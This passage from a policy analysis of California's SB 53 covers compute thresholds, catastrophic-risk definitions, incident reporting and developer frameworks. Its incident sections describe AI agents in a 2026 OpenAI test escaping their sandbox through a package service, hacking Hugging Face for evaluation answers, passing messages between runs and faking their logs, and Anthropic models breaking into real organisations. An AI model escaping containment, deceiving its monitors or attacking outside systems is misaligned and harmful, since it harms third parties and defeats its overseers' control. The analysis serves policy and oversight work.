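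According to McCandlish, public estimates had generally been too high. On 30 November, four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that training leading frontier models took roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His estimate may be right for other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Outsiders cannot check, because AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

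Under SB 53, neither the short nor the full transparency report has to state how much computing a model used. Developers determine for themselves whether a model is above the computing threshold. If a developer decides that a model is below it, the public sees no report and no reason for its absence, so outsiders could not tell an honest mistake from deliberate evasion.

### What counts towards 10^26

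The law counts the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It can therefore cover a model whose original training run fell below the threshold.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the result is a frontier model. Suppose the developer then uses another 10^25 operations to improve that model. The earlier computing counts toward the new version, so its total is 1.2 × 10^26 and it is also a frontier model, although the update alone used a tenth of the threshold. A developer therefore cannot keep a model out of the law by splitting its training into stages or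 by describing each update as a new, small project.

In the example of the $5 billion company, the new model falls outside the law only if the company trains it from scratch or builds it on another model that was small enough. If the company fine-tuned its old frontier model, the law would still cover the result.

Anthropic's figures include the computing used after initial training, as backslashN noted from a clarification by McCandlish, and this matches how the statute counts. It is less clear whether each model's figure also includes the computing used to train its predecessors. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue training earlier models instead of always starting from scratch. If Anthropic counted only the new work on an updated model, the legal total could be higher than the published one, and some models could exceed the law's threshold. The disclosure is strong evidence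 that many Claude models fall outside the law, but it does not establish whether any particular model does.

The statute is less clear about two other cases. In the first, a start-up uses little computing power to fine-tune a frontier model that another company has released openly. The result is arguably a frontier model, because its original training exceeded the computing threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the start-up has not, so it appears to have no obligations under the statute.

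The second concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The statute counts earlier computing when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", but a small model trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of the large one. On the natural reading, the large model's computing does not count. This may be the largest gap in the counting rule, since a developer can transfer ability to a new model without counting the computing that produced it.

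### The hacking incident of July 2026

The computing threshold also came up in the debate over a security incident in the summer of 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger any disclosure rule in SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). IT之家 reported that McCandlish attributed this gap to reliance on the computing threshold alone.

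That explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete. State officials concluded that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires reports only for particular kinds of harm or risk, and a model of any size can cause a serious break-in that involves none of them. A lower computing threshold would have brought more models under the law, but by itself it probably would not have made this incident reportable.

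### From rulemaking to advice

In both July and September 2025, the committee's staff warned that the bill's computing threshold could become outdated, because more efficient training might let developers build a model capable of catastrophic harm with less computing. The July version of the bill gave the Attorney General a means of responding, which the September version removed.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have replaced the statutory definition of a large developer from 1 January 2027 and revised the new definition every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the statutory definition would have stayed in force. The new test did not have to be numerical, and staff expected that it might use a model's capabilities or a company's financial resources instead of computing power.

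The Attorney General could not have used this power to extend the definition to poorly resourced developers, or to those significantly behind the frontier, without a new law. If such developers created substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with them. Any rule would also have had to take account of similar thresholds elsewhere, input from academics, industry and the open-source community, and whether developers could tell in advance that they would be covered.

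The signed law gives a similar task to the California Department of Technology, which manages the state's computer systems, but the department can only make recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature can ignore the advice, and any change requires it to pass a bill and the governor to sign it.

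Making the change by bill instead of regulation adds about a year. A regulation could have taken effect at the start of 2027. A bill that follows the department's first report and passes in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after AI developers have released another year's models.

There are good arguments for leaving the decision to elected lawmakers. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and the July text would also have let the Attorney General decide who could be sued. Companies planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars also want to know the rules before they begin, which is harder if the definition might change every January. But Newsom argued in his 2024 veto message that any framework for regulating AI must keep pace with the technology. The Working Group, which favoured revisable thresholds, even wanted a way "to change the metrics altogether".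 An annual report to the Legislature only weakly meets that request.

The EU combines a default threshold of 10^25 operations with regulatory discretion. The regulator can also consider a model's measured abilities, the size of its training data or the number of its users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold. California's law has no comparable way for officials to cover a dangerous model that used too little computing to meet its threshold.

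Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. Under SB 53 as signed, no agency can make that choice. The department can study it, and OES and the Attorney General must use the existing definitions.

Removing the Attorney General's power has had little practical effect so far, because the first new definition was not due until 1 January 2027. The power also would not have been needed to cover Claude models below the threshold, since the July text already covered the smaller models of any large developer. It would have mattered most for a well-resourced developer at the frontier that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations. Such companies will become more likely if training efficiency keeps improving. They now fall outside SB 53 altogether, and only the Legislature can bring them in.

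The Department of Technology will have to balance conflicting criteria in its recommendations. The law tells it to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A test based on computing power is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A test based on capability would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer learns a model's abilities only after training much of it.

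Pretraining loss, which Kaplan's post discussed, has a related problem. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### Local and federal rules

The September text also overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require safety audits of the AI companies based there.

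The clause is narrow. It does not affect local rules on other subjects, such as a city's own use of AI, or any rules adopted before 2025. Because it refers only to frontier developers, it seems to leave a city free to regulate a company that has never trained a model above the threshold, which is odd for a clause meant to prevent a patchwork of rules. City councils had not been the main source of AI safety law, so the backers of SB 53 probably gave up little they would have used. But if the Legislature fails to update the law, no local government in California can make up for that with its own rules for the largest developers.

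OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A frontier developer that tells OES it will follow the federal standard then complies with California's incident-reporting section for as long as it meets that standard.

A developer that chooses to comply through a designated federal standard violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet that standard. This is true even if the standard is a guidance document that is voluntary under federal law. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

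Equivalence applies only to incident reporting, so it does not let a federal rule replace the published framework or the transparency reports. Even where the standards match, the federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so OES might learn of an incident later than under its own system, or only if federal officials passed on the information. However, staff saw a possible benefit, because the clause could help establish a national reporting standard. The summary of the 8 July text in the committee's analysis lists no equivalence provision.

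Under two broader clauses, SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. Congress could therefore displace much more of the law than OES can.

### Proposals to move the line

By December 2026, the most specific proposals to widen coverage had come from AI companies. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has argued for a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, which would match the EU's default. McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company expects more of its efficiently trained models to be covered, and called that outcome reasonable.

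In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI had once opposed the law. The signed text already covers a company as soon as it begins training a frontier model, and the company's framework must address risks from internal use. But the transparency report is due only on release. The law also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through training may not yet qualify.

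The dispute over a lower threshold has also reached Congress. In October, Sacks warned of a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and he said Anthropic had written it. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By late November, he argued that the cost could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

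This objection has some force against simply replacing 10^26 with 10^25 in California's law. Every company that trained a model above the lower number would become a frontier developer and, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a short report and report incidents. The number of such companies would grow as training costs fall. The objection is much weaker against lowering the threshold only for large developers, which is what Anthropic recommended according to IT之家, because companies below $500 million in revenue would be unaffected.

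California could also cover the efficient models of 2026 without changing the threshold of 10^26 operations, by returning to the July rule. Under that rule, a large developer with one model above the threshold would be covered, and its duties would extend to its other foundation models unless it explained why they were harmless. This would cover the Claude models that now fall below the threshold without adding to the burden on start-ups. It would not cover a developer that had never exceeded the threshold. The Legislature would need a lower threshold or a different test to cover that developer.

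A federal law could influence which developers and models are covered even if it left SB 53 in force. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, this requirement would direct the department towards a stricter threshold, one-tenth of the one the Legislature chose. In 2025 the requirement might have looked more like a way for the federal government to weaken California's rules.

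## Catastrophic risk and incident reporting

Most of SB 53's duties depend on how it defines "catastrophic risk", as do two of the four kinds of incident that developers must report to the state. If a danger falls outside that definition, a developer can leave it out of its framework, however serious it is.

### What counts as catastrophic

The July committee text, printed in the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set two levels of harm. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" that involved a dangerous capability. There were four such capabilities:

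- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conducting or assisting in a cyberattack
- committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention
- evading the control of the developer or user

Wiener's text of 8 July set the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people. The committee lowered it to more than 50, and the September amendments kept that figure, so on this point the law is stricter than the bill's author had proposed. The difference could matter for a chemical attack on a single building or train.

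The September amendments narrowed the kinds of model behaviour that count towards a catastrophic risk. In the California Legislature's final text, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so helping human hackers no longer counts. For example, if a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malware but itself directs the attack, causing $2 billion of damage to hospitals, the risk of such an attack was a catastrophic risk under the July text but is not under the signed law.

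Attacks of this general kind are already happening on a smaller scale. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at Anthropic, described one to an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Guru's team investigated the case in September 2025, the same month the Legislature narrowed the definition. If a similar campaign caused a billion dollars of damage, lawyers would have to argue about whether the people doing the remaining 10 to 20 percent exercised "meaningful" oversight, because the statute doesn't define that word. In other attacks, the frontier model only assists. Guru said that attackers now split their work into small steps, give the simpler ones to weaker models and then return to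 a frontier model to finish the attack.

One argument for the narrower wording is that any model that writes good code will sometimes help a hacker, and criminal law already deals with hackers, whereas attacks that no person directs are a newer problem. But SB 53 does not apply this reasoning consistently, because it still counts expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk. A developer's framework must therefore cover the risk that a terrorist uses its model to make nerve gas, but not the risk that a terrorist uses it to help shut down a power grid.

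The September text also cut the words "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only "a single incident". Suppose a model escaped human control and stole $4 million from each of 300 companies over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July text, the thefts would have counted as one scheme. A court might still treat them as a single incident, but the developer could argue that there were 300 incidents and cite the deletion as evidence that the Legislature meant to exclude such cases.

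The amendments also added several exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion arguably reflects the Working Group's advice more than a concession, since the group's members had told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already pose. It is also fairly narrow, because a developer cannot use it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, and probably cannot use it by pointing to dozens of scattered papers that its model turned into a working recipe.

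SB 53 also exempts lawful federal government activity, so the risk that a federal agency causes mass casualties in a lawful operation using a frontier model is not a catastrophic risk under the law. The law disregards losses in share value. If a cyberattack reduces a company's market value by $5 billion but costs $200 million to repair, only the $200 million counts. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but this changes little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

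### From five reportable events to four

The law calls the events that developers must report "critical safety incidents". The July committee text had five kinds.

| Event | July committee text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access, modification or removal | The same, but only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The same, under the narrower definition of the risk |
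| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | If the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Danger threshold | When a model first reaches one that the developer has set | Not reportable |

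In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised these changes as limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". That describes the change to model weights well, but not the new condition on deception. The staff's list of thirteen changes also omits the removal of the fifth event.

The signed law requires less reporting of stolen model weights than the July text would have. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose that on 1 March a developer discovers that someone has stolen a copy of its best model's weights, and nobody has been hurt. Under the July text, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General by 16 March. Under the signed law, it does not have to tell the state, even if it suspects that a foreign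 intelligence service was responsible.

If the thief then uses the model in August to injure someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. Discovery could take a long time, because the developer would have to connect the injury to its stolen model. The state would learn of the theft only after someone had been injured, too late to warn that person.

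The theft of a model's weights by people does not fall under the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers damage from a model's own behaviour, such as evading control. This is true whatever the weights are worth, and a leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion.

The July clause was flawed because it covered any unauthorised access to weights, so an engineer who opened the wrong folder might have triggered a report to the Attorney General. Limiting the clause to theft by outsiders, or to copies that left the company, would have fixed this. The requirement of death or injury goes much further and excludes almost every theft at the time a report would be most useful.

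The committee had added the fifth event in July because developers were already publishing danger thresholds. Its analysis quoted OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models, which described them as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold soon. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report the first crossing within 15 days, whether or not it planned to release the model. Because developers set the thresholds themselves, a company could have avoided reporting by setting them high. But the event would have given the state a warning even if nothing had gone wrong, and the signed law does not include an equivalent in its list of reportable incidents.

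### The deadlines

The reporting deadlines hardly changed. Developers still have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency. The July text had paired the 24-hour limit with the words "as soon as practicable", which the September text dropped.

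The shorter list of incidents weakened the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Stolen weights and loss of control do not qualify until someone has died or been injured, so in those cases the rule can warn the authorities only of further harm. The deception clause is the one part of the list that can trigger the rule before anyone is harmed.

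In July the committee's staff justified the rule with the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. On a plain reading of the signed law, that discovery is not a critical safety incident if nobody has yet released the weapon, because no harm has resulted, the developer hasn't lost control of the model, and the model hasn't deceived it. The July text might have covered the case under its fifth event, if the model had reached a biological threshold for the first time. SB 53 would not require the developer to call the police, though a responsible company surely would.

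New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit SB 1047 had set. That limit remained after the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the act in December 2025. SB 53 ordinarily allows 15 days, but only 24 hours in an emergency. In July, the committee's staff noticed that the 15-day deadline was longer than New York's and asked whether prompt reporting was necessary for an effective response. They then added the 24-hour rule and left the 15-day deadline unchanged.

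Developers can reasonably argue that they need two weeks to report most incidents, since complicated failures take time to investigate. The September text made this deadline easier to defend by letting developers amend a report when they learn more, although amendments would have worked just as well with a 72-hour deadline. In 2026, the length of the deadline mattered much less than which events had to be reported.

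### From the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services

The July text sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the September amendments sent them to OES. The change had a practical argument behind it, since the committee's staff had already asked in July whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. OES manages emergencies, so it can do more with a new report than an office that brings lawsuits. It also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which shares intelligence on threats and coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks, as the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

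The disadvantage is that the Attorney General still enforces the law but no longer receives the reports directly. SB 53 requires OES to review developers' reports and permits it to pass them on. The law also lets members of the public report incidents, as the July text did, but OES may choose whether to review those reports. Hugging Face could have filed one after OpenAI's models hacked it in July 2026.

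The duty to report now also covers frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue, a group the July committee text left out. The Assembly's background paper, written almost a year after the law passed, omits this expansion and describes the whole act as applying to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

A report only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The September text added the requirement to disclose internal use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, as they were in the July text.

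### What OpenAI's models did in July 2026

The incident that tested these rules began during an OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026), they exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through the company's research network to a computer that was connected to the internet. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to the evaluation, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other techniques.

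The Assembly's background paper quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly connected the attack to its own test on 21 July. (The background paper dates the test itself to late July, which doesn't fit the other dates it gives.)

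John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that agents in separate sandboxes had improvised a way to pass information between test runs. An agent is a running copy of a model that acts by itself towards a goal. Lindsay said OpenAI had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its own customers' data, or that the agents had obtained Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale. He said OpenAI had stopped the tests, secured the prototype involved and redesigned its testing environment.

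A later investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research added details that matter for the law. As Pho described it for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

### Why the law did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies the clause that excluded the incident from reporting, but the reason is mostly clear from the statute.

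The catastrophic harm clause did not apply because the attack hurt nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The incident otherwise closely matched the definition, since the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered. The clauses on model weights and loss of control did not apply either, because both required death or injury. The model weights clause would not have applied even if the models had reached weights stored at Hugging Face. Any damage they did to Hugging Face's systems was property damage, which stopped counting under these two clauses on 5 September 2025.

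The deception clause is the difficult one to apply. Agents that fake their logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this clause, and it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply unless the test was also meant to elicit faked logs.

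The remaining condition, added in September, is that the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that 700 agents hiding their tracks while attacking another company demonstrated such a risk, in which case OpenAI had to file a report. One could also argue that the agents were trying to get exam answers and that nothing they did brought anyone closer to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OES seems to have taken the second view, or not to have considered the clause decisive.

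Public discussion has mostly passed over this possibility. Both KQED and the Assembly's background paper summarised the reporting duty as covering death, injury and very large damage, and left out deception altogether. Snow testified on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs later that month, so the strongest evidence for reporting came out after OES had given its answer. (All of this assumes that the models were above 10^26 operations.)

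The matter remained unsettled at the hearing, where OpenAI's Lindsay said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings and that he could not give a categorical classification until the company finished its investigation.

### Whether the July text would have caught it

The July committee text would very probably have required a report, for two reasons. Its deception clause had no condition about catastrophic risk, so the faked logs could have been enough. Its loss-of-control clause covered any amount of damage to tangible or intangible property, and models that escape from a sandbox, break into a company's production servers and take over outside computers have almost certainly caused some damage, if only the cost of cleaning up. OpenAI could have disputed either point, but it would have had to win on both to avoid reporting.

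The state would have learned little more from a report on the July attack than from the account OpenAI published on 21 July. Even if the company had discovered the attack on 9 July, the day it began, the report would not have been due until 24 July, at the end of the 15-day reporting period.

The July text could have made a bigger difference in May. Mission Local reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month, and that Reuters had later linked the company to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had realised by the end of May that its agents were deceiving its monitoring or damaging other people's property, the July text would have required a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. How much OpenAI understood at the time isn't public. The investigators had access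 only to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

It is less clear that the July text would have covered the incidents at other companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Guru told the hearing that Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the internet connection open, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. The organisations it attacked had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. It is debatable whether this was a "loss of control", since the model was doing roughly what its instructions asked, but to the wrong organisations, and it was not obviously deceiving its developer.

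One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, according to Guru, so only the July text could have required a report on it.

### What Wiener said

Mission Local reported in September 2026 that Wiener, AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee considered it a mistake in hindsight to have scuttled "the original bill". This was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, not an earlier draft of SB 53. Wiener told the site he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident because the state would have had several ways to trigger the bill. He did not say he regretted the 2025 amendments.

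When the hack first became public in July, Wiener had defended the signed law, telling KQED that he still thought it was strong and that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He added that the work was not finished, because AI was changing so fast. The two statements are compatible, since Wiener blames the governor's veto for the gap and treats SB 53 as the best he could get afterwards.

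This account omits the July committee version of SB 53, which Wiener had agreed to and which would probably have covered the incident without any of SB 1047's audits or shutdown requirements. The gap that the hack exposed resulted at least as much from a few words added to and removed from the list of critical safety incidents in September 2025 as from the veto of SB 1047 a year earlier. Wiener was running for Congress when he made these comments and had little reason to dwell on amendments he had accepted.

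Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, made a similar argument about the veto. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to take measures against losing control of their models. His argument concerns preventing such incidents, which no version of SB 53's reporting rules would have done directly.

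### Reports received so far

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) does not appear to have published a count yet of the critical safety incidents developers have reported. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If OES has received only one or two reports, it may be hard to describe them usefully without revealing which company they came from.

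A low number of incident reports could mean that few serious incidents happened, that the definition excluded those that did, or that companies failed to report them. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had shaped the July text, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OES has no routine way to check compliance, because each developer decides whether an event qualifies and reports nothing if it decides the event does not.

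Bauer-Kahan also said that the law left "gaping holes" in the information the state needs to manage a very significant cyberattack that does less than $1 billion of damage. She slightly overstated the test for loss of control, which requires one injury, not 50. But the $1 billion threshold does apply to a cyberattack that injures nobody, unless the deception clause covers it.

Without a report, the state had to seek information itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and then served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026). A subpoena can obtain far more than the short statement SB 53 requires. But Bonta could investigate only because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and OpenAI had chosen to explain it.

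### Proposals to widen reporting

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and specified which incidents developers should look for. According to Constantin, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably Anthropic's three cases, without requiring proof of injury, damage or deception. The word "could" might also extend it to failed attempts. In that respect the proposal goes further than the July text, which required actual damage when a developer lost control of a model.

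The proposal is much narrower in other respects. It concerns harm to outsiders, so it would not cover agents that deceive their developer or move through the developer's internal network without attacking anyone else, which is how the July incident began. A report at that stage would give the state its best chance of learning about a problem before it spreads. The proposal also wouldn't restore the duty to report stolen weights, a case in which the company is the victim and disclosure would embarrass it.

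Anthropic has emphasised the computing threshold instead. At the hearing, Guru suggested reconsidering the threshold because less capable models, including one involved in Anthropic's own incidents, were now doing dangerous things too.

Newsom responded on the day of the hearing by announcing an AI cyber defence programme within the Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre, which would use AI to defend California's networks, belonged to the same office that receives AI incident reports, but developers did not have to tell that office when their models hacked someone. Five weeks later, Newsom asked in an executive order whether the state should widen the definition of a reportable incident.

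Singer and colleagues concluded in November that California would need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents to the government. They also listed how to triage the information it receives among the state's early decisions. (One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined OES.) Triage will become harder if the definition widens. A broad enough rule would have required reports on the incidents involving the German website, the three organisations that Claude entered and Hugging Face, and might also have required them for thousands of failed or trivial attempts in testing.

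The Legislature could fix much of the problem with small edits, as the July list shows. Restoring property damage to the loss-of-control clause, perhaps with a minimum amount to exclude trivial cases, would cover most successful break-ins by models that escape their developer's control. Removing the catastrophic-risk condition would make deception reportable before anyone outside the company is harmed. These changes would require a bill, because OES has no power to rewrite the definition, but they wouldn't require a new agency or deadline.

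## Published safety documents and reports on internal use

Incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong, so for earlier warning SB 53 relies on three kinds of documents that large frontier developers write themselves: a general account of how they manage catastrophic risk, a report with each new frontier model, and assessments of the models they use internally. The September amendments kept all three but reduced what each must contain, and they ended public access to the assessments of internal use.

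### From protocol to framework

The July committee text, as printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required a safety and security protocol that described ten subjects "in specific detail". The signed law also lists ten subjects but requires a frontier AI framework to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. The final wording below comes from Public.Law's online copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

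| Subject | July committee text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | The thresholds, how the developer will tell whether a model has reached them, and what it will do then | Approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
| Testing | Procedures for malfunction, misuse and loss of control | No separate item |
| Safeguards | What they are and how the developer judges whether they work | Approach to applying them, and to reviewing them before release or extensive internal use |
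| Outside evaluators | How far, and how, the developer will use them to assess risks and safeguards | Approach to using them for the same purposes |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Whether the developer can promptly shut down the copies it controls | Dropped |
| Incident response | Procedures, whom the developer will notify, and when | Approach to identifying and responding to incidents |
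| Outside standards | Nothing | Approach to using national and international standards and industry best practice |
| Internal governance | Nothing | Approach to making sure staff carry out the framework |

A developer might test whether its model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the July text, it would have had to publish its threshold for this risk, how it tests the model against that threshold, and what it will do if the model reaches it. The threshold might be, for example, that novices with the model complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices with a search engine. Under the signed law, the same developer could arguably write only that it sets thresholds with advice from biologists, tests models against them before release and adds safeguards where appropriate.

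It is unclear how specific a framework must be. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the framework as including "the capability thresholds the developer will use", which suggests that it must state the thresholds themselves. But the statute requires the developer to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds", and a company could read that as requiring it to describe only its method.

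Removing the shutdown item is harder to justify than most of the other cuts. The July text only required a developer to say whether it could shut a model down, which would have taken one sentence. If the item had stayed in the bill, the state could already have had each large developer's public answer to that simpler question when Newsom asked in September 2026 whether a "kill switch" for frontier models was feasible.

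### Where the duties became firmer

The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the signed law adds "comply with". The addition makes a company's published promises legally binding, though both sides had apparently already understood the July wording in much the same way. The Secure AI Project's July letter said that developers would have to "write, publish, and follow" their protocols. The trade associations complained that a developer could become "beholden" to a safeguard by mentioning it in its protocol. Without the new words, a company might have argued in court that a developer can implement a policy in general while departing from it in a particular case.

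The yearly review is a clearer addition. The July text would have allowed a developer to leave its protocol unchanged for years, while the final text requires it to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Both texts require a developer that materially changes its document to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

The governance item is also new. A developer could use it to state in its framework who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and whether anyone can overrule that person. The July text covered the tests and safeguards but not who was responsible for them.

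A weakness of both versions is that a company has to follow its own document but can also rewrite it, and apparently has up to 30 days to tell the public. It could relax a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 10 June and publish the change on 30 June. The requirement to justify the change deters this somewhat, since the company would have to explain the timing.

### Reports on new models

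The July text would have required a large developer to publish a report with each model release, giving the results of its risk assessments and safeguard tests. The developer would have had to explain why the evidence supported those results, whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and why and how it decided to release the model. It would also have had to disclose any limitations in the assessments.

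Wiener's text of 8 July had required those reasons only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk". Few companies would have been willing to say that about their own product, so the clause might never have applied. The committee removed the condition, so companies would have had to give reasons for every release.

The signed law replaces all this with four summaries, covering the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps taken under the framework. The developer no longer has to explain why it released the model. Its framework describes how it uses risk assessments in release decisions, so the public can learn the general procedure but not how the developer applied it to a particular model.

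For instance, a company might report in its summary that a model stayed below its threshold for cyberattacks in tests by its own staff and one outside group. The July text would also have required the company to disclose the scores and any important limitation, such as the use of an earlier version of the model in the tests. The company would also have had to disclose the outside group's access and the restrictions on what the group could say.

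Developers can include the summaries in a system card or model card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. This avoids duplication, but model cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that some models are safer than others, a problem committee staff pointed out in both of their analyses. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law prescribes no common format for the summaries and only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

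Frontier developers below the revenue line have to publish only seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
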